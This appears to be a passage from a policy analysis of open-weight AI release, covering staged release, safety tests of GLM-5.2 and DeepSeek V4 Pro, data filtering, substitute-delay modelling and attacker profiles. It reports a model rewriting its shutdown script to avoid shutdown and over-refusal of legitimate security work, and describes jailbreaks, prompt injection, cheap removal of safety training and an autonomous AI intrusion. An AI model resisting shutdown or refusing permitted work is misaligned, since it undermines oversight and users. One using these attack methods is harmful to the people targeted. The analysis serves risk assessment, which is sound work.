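During a staged release, the developer has the controls available at the model's current level of access, and it can change its plans until it publishes the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses ways to add a stage between a hosted service and a full download. A developer could give users part of a model and keep the remaining layers on its server, so that the model stops working if the developer cuts the connection. But the two computers would have to exchange data for every token, which is slow, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also publish encrypted weights that work only on requests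 the developer has encrypted, but existing methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than any frontier-class model. If a rival publishes an equally capable model during a staged release, the developer can still use the remaining time to fix its own model's faults, but the delay no longer keeps the capability from people willing to switch to the rival's model.

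At the hosted level, the developer has all six controls and runs the app as well as the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. This kind of correction remains mostly effective when rivals publish equally capable models, because most users had not asked for the fault and had no reason to look for it elsewhere. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

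API providers have the same six controls but may know less about the people using the model. If a company builds a product on the API, the provider may be able to identify the company but not its customers. A provider that offers remote fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, but Casper and colleagues consider reliably detecting disguised harmful examples an unsolved problem. API customers can also switch providers easily, sometimes by changing a setting, though another company hosting a copy of the model can check and monitor them too. To avoid all provider-side controls, customers must run the model themselves, which is expensive for the largest models.

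Once a model is downloadable, its developer controls only its own hosted version. The developer can ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove the weights. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users but not to determined ones, and it achieves even less if an equal model is available elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but products built on the old one keep its flaws until the companies behind them update. Researchers are developing watermarks, identifying marks hidden in the weights, that would help trace where a model has spread but would not stop anyone from using a copy.

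A fully open release leaves the developer with the same few controls. A developer that removed dangerous material before training would also need to keep it out of the published dataset.

Suppose a provider's filter stops 100 people who want help with an attack. If 70 give up and 30 switch to an unfiltered model that is equally capable, the filter prevents 70 attempts, but the provider can no longer watch or report the other 30. In practice, the share who switch would depend on how determined people are and how much the alternative costs.

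Some users get past a provider's safeguards without switching to another model. When the non-profit FAR.AI tested two hosted models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, it turned up hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many subjects. The companies can patch their hosted models when they learn of such prompts.

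### How well GLM-5.2 refuses

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its trained refusals. Tests of an unaltered open-weight model therefore show how it responds to users who have not removed them.

CAISI ran such tests on GLM-5.2 in July 2026. In one, it sent the model 30 requests about hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, both without a jailbreak and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed.

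By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome. The model had up to 300 turns to develop a working attack on each flaw. The tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and a security researcher might do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is. An attacker who leaves out the purpose can therefore get a good deal of help without removing any safeguard.

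GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show how useful the answers would be to someone planning harm.

CAISI tested the American models with their public filters on and GLM-5.2 without added filters, as it would run on a private server. This fairly compares what users of each model encounter, but it does not show which company trained its model to refuse more reliably, because the filters may have caused some of the American refusals. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models, because it used only prompts and left the trained refusals in place.

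Other tests also found that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would do practical hacking work. The safety non-profit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it. TechInformed reports that the British and American institutes found Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. A commentary in Just Security calls the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak" and cites a DeepSeek model that complied with all of CAISI's requests for help with hacking and online scams. GLM-5.2 does not entirely fit that description, because it refused most of the openly malicious requests.

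In-model safeguards against hidden instructions remain useful after a download because the people running the model want to keep them. An outsider can hide instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read, tricking the agent into working against its own user. CAISI tried 31 public attacks of this kind against GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

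### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without filters

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives more direct evidence of the protection lost when a model runs without provider-side safeguards. Concordia AI, which also runs a platform in China for monitoring frontier model risks, tested the August version of V4 Pro with and without added filters and other guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and did not let DeepSeek review the findings.

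In one set of tests where the model could avoid being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Even someone who downloads the weights just to write software, with no interest in misuse, would run the model without these guardrails unless they installed them.

Concordia AI advises caution with these percentages because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse in ordinary use. The assessment also found that V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods, so a rewritten script in a test does not mean the model could escape control in practice.

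The guardrails also helped against attempts to get around the model's refusals. When Concordia AI adapted its jailbreaks to the model's responses, V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the subject, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models.

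V4 Pro was less capable than the best open-weight models in all five areas Concordia AI tested, including hacking and biology. It could help a person find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. Concordia AI points out that a less capable model can still be riskier to deploy if its protections are weaker.

Companies that host open-weight models can add their own filters. Mistral, a French AI company, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A business could run it alongside V4 Pro to protect its customers and staff.

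### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

The researchers collected keywords from about 24,000 biology documents and used a program to flag every training document that contained at least two of them. The stricter version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, which were 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and cleared nearly half of them. This review took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

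The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about weapons-related biology, while their performance in other subjects did not noticeably change. On the version of the test that was hardest to answer by guessing, they did no better than chance. The questions covered background knowledge that experts use as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so the results do not directly measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

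The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps (adjustments of the weights), more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training did. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the protections added after training. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own business is therefore less likely to make it dangerous by accident.

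Filtering did not stop the models from using information that a person supplied. The filtered models could still answer questions when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped with this problem, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can already find the relevant documents may not gain much from the model. That is true when the person needs a simple fact, but a model might still help a beginner understand and combine difficult documents.

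#### What it costs to undo a filter

Ten thousand training steps are cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that one of the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning runs took nearly ten hours on a single advanced chip, or about $50. They put the cost of reversing the filter at under $100. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text and knows how to use it, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the text would be.

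Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and removed viral proteins from the training data of some. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. On one test, increasing model size improved the filtered models' performance only 36% as much as the unfiltered models' on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

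Further training on the removed data restored the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but only $47 to $79 for the largest. All these models were hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, so undoing a filter on a frontier-class model would probably cost more, but it would still be far cheaper than training one from scratch.

#### Where filtering works best

Filtering seems to work better for a whole field of science than for a general tendency, such as writing abusive text. Casper and colleagues also report that one attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective, which suggests that the method's details matter. They are unsure whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that had never seen a software exploit might be worse at finding and repairing flaws. Filtering may be least suitable for hacking, the dangerous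 ability for which testers have most precisely measured how far open-weight models lag.

According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier laboratories already do some basic filtering of training data. Removing whole documents can discard useful text because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Filtering individual tokens is meant to reduce this loss.

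Another approach, described in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), is to confine the unwanted knowledge to a small set of weights during training and then delete those weights. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this would give the developer two versions of the model. It could offer the complete version to vetted users through a hosted service and publish the other for anyone to download. The experiments in *Beyond Data Filtering* used models with at most 254 million parameters, and they used harmless knowledge, such as Spanish, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

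### Training a model to resist changes

Developers have also tried to make a finished model's safeguards harder to remove. For example, they may train the model while simulating an attacker's changes, or try to erase a particular kind of knowledge from it. These methods take much less compute than retraining on filtered data, but they do not work reliably.

Developers of such defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues found that in tests by other researchers, the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, and found that current defences largely fail.

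A developer can also measure what its model could do if someone altered it. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss and reported that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The test can stop a developer from relying on refusals that will not last, though it does not make the model safer.

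### When filters block defenders

Hosted controls also have drawbacks, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the best-documented example. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attacker got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several of the company's computer clusters over a weekend. An autonomous AI system carried out the whole attack, using many short-lived virtual machines.

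Commercial APIs refused to analyse the attack log because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. Using its own copy of GLM-5.2, the company's security team finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model privately also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

GLM-5.2 worked with dangerous code when nobody stated a malicious purpose. That willingness worried CAISI in its hacking tests, but the security team needed it. Z.ai had published the model only about four weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Without GLM-5.2, the team would have had to use a weaker open-weight model or persuade a provider to make an exception.

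When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models had been involved (Fortune, 2026). A closed developer had reduced the safeguards on its own model for a test, so the attacker was neither a customer who had evaded a provider's filter nor someone using downloaded weights. Other safeguards obstructed Hugging Face, but it said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models and passed its experience on to the providers.

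Commey notes that nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work or how long it takes to get an exception, and that Hugging Face did not name the providers. Nobody compared GLM-5.2 with a hosted model whose filters had been relaxed, either. The incident shows that filters can block urgent defensive work, but not that publishing weights is the only solution.

Commey suggests that providers could set up an emergency mode for incident responders they have already identified. Each responder would receive access for a particular case in a separate workspace, with secure logs that the provider could review afterwards. The provider could still monitor use and withdraw access, but would remove the filters that hindered the responders' work. But attackers might steal a responder's login, and the victim would still have to send sensitive material to another company. A private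 copy of a vetted model would avoid the need to send that material, and the developer could supply the copy without publishing the weights.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack could help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. According to The Next Web, he told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Hugging Face had AI specialists, suitable computers and a team that could change its methods during an incident. A hospital may have old equipment that is hard to update and few people to do the work, so access to the same model would help it much less.

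A hospital can still benefit indirectly if its software suppliers use open-weight models to find and repair flaws, but it has to install the repairs before attackers exploit the flaws. Papadatos is probably right that attackers can often start using a new capability sooner than an organisation like this can. But this is a reason to withhold a model only if withholding it keeps the capability from those attackers. A ransomware gang that already has an equally capable model can change its tactics just as quickly whether or not another developer releases one.

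## Which users are delayed when a developer withholds a model

Withholding a model delays the users who can't get a substitute, meaning another model good enough for their particular task. Some people can get a substitute much more easily than others, so one user may have to wait while another does not. Opponents of restriction often argue that withholding a model is pointless once a substitute exists, but it still delays the people who can't get that substitute.

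### The argument from substitutes

In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the directive, saying it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them (AP, *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions*, 2026). Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers, and that defenders must assume their adversaries already have frontier models or slightly older ones.

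Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, asks whether a restriction reduces risk or "mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer". The security researcher Bruce Schneier predicts in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* that other models will match Mythos and Fable within months, and that open models will take slightly longer. His forecast has held up fairly well for one important ability, since GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Capdevielle's claim is harder to check, because it is an assumption about what adversaries have.

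Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that restriction can push people towards services and computers that nobody monitors. Between October 2024 and May 2025, one smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips under US export controls. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that their employees used banned AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but they don't measure how many others gave up. Gomes objects to restriction without a supervised alternative, and expects that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more users where someone can audit them.

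### Three groups of users

Commey tests the argument by dividing users into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to seek a substitute when a developer withholds its model. They might steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or download a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers act only when access is easy. Defenders include software maintainers, companies and public bodies, and many lack the money, staff or legal freedom to use the sophisticated attackers' methods.

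Commey assumes that each group obtains an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ. At a rate of 0.95 a year, the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.95, or 1.05 years. The rates for separate routes add, so theft at 0.30 a year and foreign releases at 0.65 would together give 0.95.

Attackers can also remove a model's safeguards through hosted access. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't necessarily withhold a dangerous capability from every attacker.

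### How much time withholding takes away

Commey measures how long each group has the capability, giving less weight to later time. The discount rate, ρ, is 0.35 a year, so time one year away counts about 70% as much as the present, and time two years away counts about 50% as much.

If a user gets a substitute at time T and keeps it, the discounted time with the capability is e^(−ρT) ÷ ρ. Since T is uncertain, Commey takes the average. With a constant rate λ, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ ÷ (λ + ρ), which gives

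A = λ ÷ (ρ(λ + ρ))

A user who has the model from the start gets 1 ÷ ρ, or 2.86 discounted years. Withholding the model reduces this by 1 ÷ ρ − A, which simplifies to 1 ÷ (λ + ρ).

| Group | Rate λ per year | Average wait | Discounted years with a substitute | Discounted years lost to withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 2.09 | 0.77 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 1.90 | 0.95 |
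| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | No substitute expected | About 0 | About 2.86 |

At these rates, withholding a model leaves sophisticated attackers with about 0.18 more discounted years of access than defenders. This supports the security experts' complaint, because withholding delays defenders more than the attackers who worry governments most. But opportunistic attackers lose three times as much time as defenders, and nearly four times as much as sophisticated attackers.

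Commey chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them. Attackers have an advantage over defenders only if they find substitutes faster. Assuming a constant rate is also a simplification, because a capable open-weight release can give thousands of people a substitute on the same day.

### What release adds by a given date

A developer may care more about who will have the capability on a particular date, such as a year from now. At a constant rate, the chance that a group still has no substitute at time t is e^(−λt). If the model gives that group a useful capability worth q, immediate release adds

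q · e^(−λt)

to the capability it can expect to have by then. After one year, release adds about 0.39q for sophisticated attackers, 0.50q for defenders and nearly all of q for opportunistic attackers with no substitute.

These figures assume that the model is equally useful to everyone. Commey's own baseline sets q at 1.10 for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders, which brings the one-year gains closer together, at 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders. For dates less than about seven months away, release adds more for attackers. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model by choosing a different date.

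Commey gives two further counterexamples to the idea that release mainly helps defenders:

- Defenders may find substitutes faster. If their rate is 1.5 a year and the sophisticated attackers' rate is 0.2, release adds 0.22q for defenders after one year and 0.82q for attackers, about 3.7 times as much.
- The model may be far more useful for attack. Suppose attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to attackers. Release then adds 0.68 for attackers and 0.61 for defenders, even though attackers were less likely to need it.

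A closed developer might approve a large company for early access while that company's smaller suppliers wait much longer. An average delay for all defenders can therefore hide the people whom restriction harms most.

#### When the substitute is public

The kind of substitute also matters. Suppose rivals publish adequate open-weight models that all three groups can use, at a rate of 2 a year, so the average wait for one is six months. This adds 2 to every group's rate and cuts the sophisticated attackers' advantage over defenders from 0.18 discounted years to 0.02. After one year, release adds only 0.05q for sophisticated attackers, 0.07q for defenders and 0.14q for opportunistic attackers.

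When a good substitute is already public, withholding another model does not stop many attackers or deprive defenders of much. The argument that restriction hurts defenders most is stronger when attackers rely on theft or other routes that defenders cannot use.

#### When both sides gain

A release that makes defenders more capable does not necessarily make them safer, because it may also strengthen their attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which defenders' welfare depends on the gap between the two sides. If both receive the same model, defenders may have to work harder just to keep their position.

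In Commey's baseline, which also measures this gap, attackers start 0.05 ahead. Once both sides have a published model with default safeguards, defenders are 0.16 ahead. That result depends on an extra 0.55 that Commey attributes to many independent defenders, who know different software, languages and organisations. Without this addition, attackers would be 0.32 ahead. The case for release in this example depends on whether wider access produces additional protection. Download counts are not enough to establish that, because a defender who downloads a model may never use it to repair anything.

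### When open release beats control

Commey compares all the benefits and harms of release to decide whether it is better overall. In the simplest version, harm rises in proportion to the attackers' capability. Here h is the yearly harm that sophisticated attackers do with the model, and K is the net value of everything else that release changes: protection by defenders and other benefits, minus opportunistic misuse and the harm from being unable to recall the weights.

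Release gives sophisticated attackers 1 ÷ (λ + ρ) more discounted years with the capability. It is therefore better than controlled access when

K > h ÷ (λ + ρ)

The faster these attackers would have found a substitute, the less harm release adds. Solving for λ gives the threshold above which release is better:

threshold = h ÷ K − ρ

The examples below use invented values of K, with h set to 1 and ρ to 0.35.

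| Value of everything else, K | Threshold rate per year | When open release is better |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | None | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | If attackers' average wait is under 7 months |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | If attackers' average wait is under 13 months |
| 3.0 | None | Always |

No threshold exists in the first case because release does more harm than good even if sophisticated attackers gain nothing from it. This could happen if opportunistic misuse is severe or if being unable to recall the weights is a large drawback. In the last case, the benefits are so large that release is better even if sophisticated attackers would never have found a substitute.

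Once an adversary has an equal model, release adds nothing to the adversary's capability, and h ÷ (λ + ρ) falls to zero. Release is then the better choice only if K is positive, so it is wrong to claim that withholding is pointless in that case.

In Commey's baseline values, for example, safeguarded release brings 0.26 units a year in benefits such as privacy, competition and local control, and adds 0.21 units a year of opportunistic misuse. The harm from being unable to recall the weights is 0.38 units, equivalent to 0.13 a year at this discount rate. The harms of release therefore exceed its benefits by about 0.08 units a year, unless the additional protection from defenders is worth more than that. If a hostile state has a substitute, there is one less reason to withhold the model, but the other reasons may be enough.

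### Comparing four release policies

Commey also runs a more detailed comparison, in which harm grows faster as attackers pull further ahead. It covers four policies:

- Controlled access keeps the model on a hosted service or limits it to approved users.
- Defender-first release gives selected defenders the model before the public gets the weights.
- Safeguarded open weights come with default protections, such as trained refusals, that users can remove.
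- Minimally restricted open weights come with few or no such protections.

The model assumes that sophisticated attackers remove the default safeguards, so the safeguards affect only opportunistic misusers and defenders. In the baseline, they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. UK AISI agrees that safeguards can help against unsophisticated users even when the safeguards are trivial to disable, but it doesn't quantify the effect.

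The 62% could be too high if someone else removes the safeguards and shares the result. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and warns that these groups affect one another. A professional team can publish an altered model that ordinary users then download and run, so an opportunistic attacker may only need to find that copy.

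#### The simulation

Commey tested 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, including how quickly each side finds substitutes, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of release, and calculated which policy gave the best overall result for each combination. Commey then repeated the test with narrower and wider ranges for the inputs.

| Policy | Share of cases where it was best, main ranges | Share with wider ranges |
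|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, and the 43.6% for safeguarded release is not the probability that it is the right choice for a real model. With wider ranges, controlled access came first in almost as many cases as safeguarded release, and with narrower ranges it came first in only 7.7%. Each combination also counts equally, whether or not it resembles an existing model.

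Some options won by very small margins. At the baseline values, defender-first release came first with a score of −1.067, just ahead of safeguarded open weights at −1.112. Controlled access was further back at −1.459, and minimally restricted weights came last at −1.955. The units have no direct real-world meaning, so the order matters more than the scores. A modest change in the inputs could reverse the order of the top two.

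The simulation is more useful for finding out which inputs matter. The table compares how often controlled access was best when an input was in the lowest quarter of its main range and when it was in the highest quarter.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers' speed in finding substitutes, relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
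| Benefits of wider release | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Cost of a serious failure in the controlled system | 25.8% | 12.7% |

Opportunistic misuse changed the result almost three times as much as the speed of substitution did. Faster substitution weakens the case for control, as opponents of restriction argue, but controlled access was still the best policy in about an eighth of cases where sophisticated attackers found substitutes quickly. An argument based only on what hostile states can obtain therefore omits opportunistic misuse, which can matter more.

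The benefits of release also had a larger effect than substitution speed. Commey varied these benefits only by scaling together all the policies' advantages over controlled access, so the simulation would not show the effect of safeguarded release having large benefits and defender-first release very few, or the reverse.

### Similar scores and adequate substitutes

The argument from substitutes assumes that the substitute can do the same task. General test scores are weak evidence of this. Kimi K3 scored close to the frontier overall but failed to exploit any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run arbitrary code.

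Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* shows how much the answer can differ even within hacking. The company ran its own copy of Kimi K3 on three sets of tests. The model solved several short technical tasks, including ones on cryptography and browser exploitation. Of the open-weight models Irregular had tested, it was also the first to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. But it solved nothing in FrontierCyber, where a model must find and demonstrate new flaws in real targets.

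At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved anything in CyScenarioBench. Closed models first did so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 reached that level within months, though it still trailed the best closed models on the hardest tests. Irregular attributes this gap mainly to reliability and efficiency over long tasks, and less to basic security knowledge.

Even with that gap, a model could be an adequate substitute for an attacker who can keep trying, though it could be a poor one for an attacker who can't. Suppose a model completes an attack in one run out of ten, as Kimi K3 did on the simulated company network. An attacker would have an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, but only a 19% chance in two.

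Defenders' needs differ too. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, but it may not be as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws before an attacker does. Commey's model does not capture such differences, because it treats each user as either having an adequate substitute or not. To apply it, a developer would need separate estimates for finding flaws, carrying out an intrusion, investigating one and deploying repairs.

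This objection weakens as open-weight models improve. It is a reason to withhold a model that is clearly better at a dangerous task, but only until rivals match it on that task.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can publish a model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are published, so waiting has some value when the developer doesn't know how dangerous the model is. While it waits, it may learn that someone has found a new way to misuse the model, or that a supposed substitute is much weaker than expected.

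A rival's release reduces this value but does not remove it. If the rival's model is equally capable of every relevant harm, attackers already have that capability permanently. If the two models differ, publishing the second permanently gives attackers its new strengths, and future fine-tuning may reveal abilities that neither developer found. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, so a developer has little basis for assuming they add none.

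The harm from being unable to reverse a release is also hard to quantify. Commey represents it as a one-off expected loss, so the analyst must estimate how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. A small change in either estimate could outweigh months of defensive work. Commey's baseline also assumes no comparable loss under controlled access, although someone could compromise the provider or a government could take control of access. Commey does vary that loss in the simulations, and controlled access is the better option less often when the loss is high.

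### Releases that prompt other releases

When a developer releases a model, it may lead rivals to publish theirs. Rivals may want to win back customers, and they can learn from the published model or train their own models on its output. The argument from substitutes, that a release will change little because somebody else will soon publish an equal model, usually overlooks this effect because it assumes rivals' decisions are fixed.

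Suppose two developers each prefer to keep their models closed, but each expects the other to publish within three months. Both may publish to get ahead of the other, which makes both predictions come true. Each can then point to the other's model as a substitute for its own, although neither would have published if it had expected the other to wait.

Commey's model cannot capture this, because it assumes the developer's decision does not affect how quickly users find substitutes. It also starts after the developer has finished the AI model, so it leaves out the effect of a release on the next generation. If one release speeds up the next, a full estimate has to include some of both the later harm and the later benefit.

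It is uncertain how much one developer's decision to release or withhold a model influences its rivals. Other companies released more open-weight models after DeepSeek published R1, but many had their own commercial reasons to do so. A developer with little influence can reasonably assume that its decision won't change its rivals' plans, but the leading laboratories probably cannot, since others watch their releases closely and copy their methods.

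Worry about further releases can also go too far. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that calls to restrict open-weight models after Mythos Preview reduced many unknowns to one simple policy, which might leave defenders less prepared. Later releases can also help defenders, so evidence that one release leads to another does not show that the sequence is harmful.

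### What a developer would have to measure

The labels "sophisticated" and "opportunistic" describe attackers too broadly to inform a release decision. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes describing potential attackers by six attributes, each with four or five levels. The last column gives an example of how each attribute affects a test.

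| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level | What the tester has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts in an existing app | Develops methods beyond the current state of the art | Whether to use only prompts or also fine-tune the model |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has expert mastery | Whether participants should be novices or specialists |
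| Organisational capacity | One person or a very small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people | Whether one person or a team uses the model |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | Which tools and equipment to provide |
| Financial capacity | Less than $1,000 | More than $10 million | How many tokens and attempts to pay for |
| Time horizon | Less than a day | More than six months | How long the test should last |

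Zhang based the levels on research into terrorism, weapons and cybercrime. The financial levels, for example, draw on a study of 40 terrorist plots in western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The evidence is thinner at the top of the scale, and Zhang calls the highest financial level preliminary. The time levels are also approximate, because the terrorism data cover planning before an attack while the hacking data cover how long intruders stay in a network.

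#### Two attackers with different needs

One of Zhang's profiles is a five-person criminal group that wants money. It can build software around an AI model, controls its own infrastructure and has between $50,000 and $1 million, but it knows little about its targets and wants results within a week. Another is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone and can plan for months, but has less than $1,000 and limited experience with AI.

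Calling both the group and the researcher "moderately capable" would hide important differences between them. Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps the group research its targets and fill gaps in its knowledge. For the researcher, help with planning would be more relevant than answers to textbook questions.

The criminal group could also afford a private substitute for the withheld model, while the researcher might be able to afford only a monitored one. If 16 rented chips cost $48 an hour, the group could run a private copy of an open-weight model like Kimi K3 for a week for about $8,100. The researcher's $1,000 would last less than 21 hours. The researcher could buy hosted access more cheaply, but the host might notice suspicious requests.

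#### Vague descriptions of attackers

Developers often don't specify who might misuse a model or what skills and resources those people would have. Zhang examined the safety policies that 12 frontier developers had published by April 2026. Some policies used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and others named a type of harm without describing who might cause it. Magic, an AI coding company, was more specific about one hacking threat. It described an attacker with three months, $1 million for computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate.

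Most of the detailed descriptions came from developers of closed models. Major open-weight developers, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had published little on the subject. Z.ai has since helped write the framework that distinguishes four kinds of user, though its descriptions of them are much less detailed than Zhang's profiles.

Vague descriptions of attackers make it hard to compare tests. If one laboratory gives a model five attempts at a task and another gives it 100, they may be testing for attackers with very different budgets, and their results could disagree even if the models are equally capable. Vague descriptions also make it hard to estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds, because the estimate depends on what a particular attacker could already do without the model.

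#### From profiles to a release decision

Zhang's taxonomy describes attackers but does not estimate how soon they would find a substitute for a withheld model. A developer could combine it with Commey's model by estimating that time for each profile and each dangerous task, listing the possible routes separately. The developer would also need similar profiles for defenders, including those outside large companies and rich countries. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 had the graphics processors used for AI.

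The date a rival publishes its weights would give a developer only a starting point for estimating how long withholding a model delays each group of users. Commey recommends recording when a model is announced, when hosted access opens, when the weights appear and when a particular group can use them. For defenders, the developer would also need to know how long they take, once they have access, to develop a repair, test it and get people to install it.

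The number of opportunistic attackers may be the hardest quantity to estimate, even though opportunistic misuse had the largest effect on controlled access in Commey's simulation. Security researchers have detailed records of how past attackers behaved, but people who act only when access becomes easy may leave none while a model is withheld. A developer could look for clues in abuse of its hosted service or in what happened after similar models became public, but neither would show how many people will try something new with a more capable model.

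## How much time staged release gives defenders

Staged release usually means giving selected defenders a model first, so that they can search their own software for flaws, write fixes and get users to install them before attackers have an equally capable model. This head start, called the defender window, protects people only if somebody uses it to repair software. AISI similarly sees the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed systems.

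Defenders' head start ends when the developer opens access to everyone or when attackers get a substitute, whichever comes first. By then, defenders need to have fixed the flaws and users need to have installed the fixes. A fix does not protect users who have not installed it, and it can show an attacker where the flaw is.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

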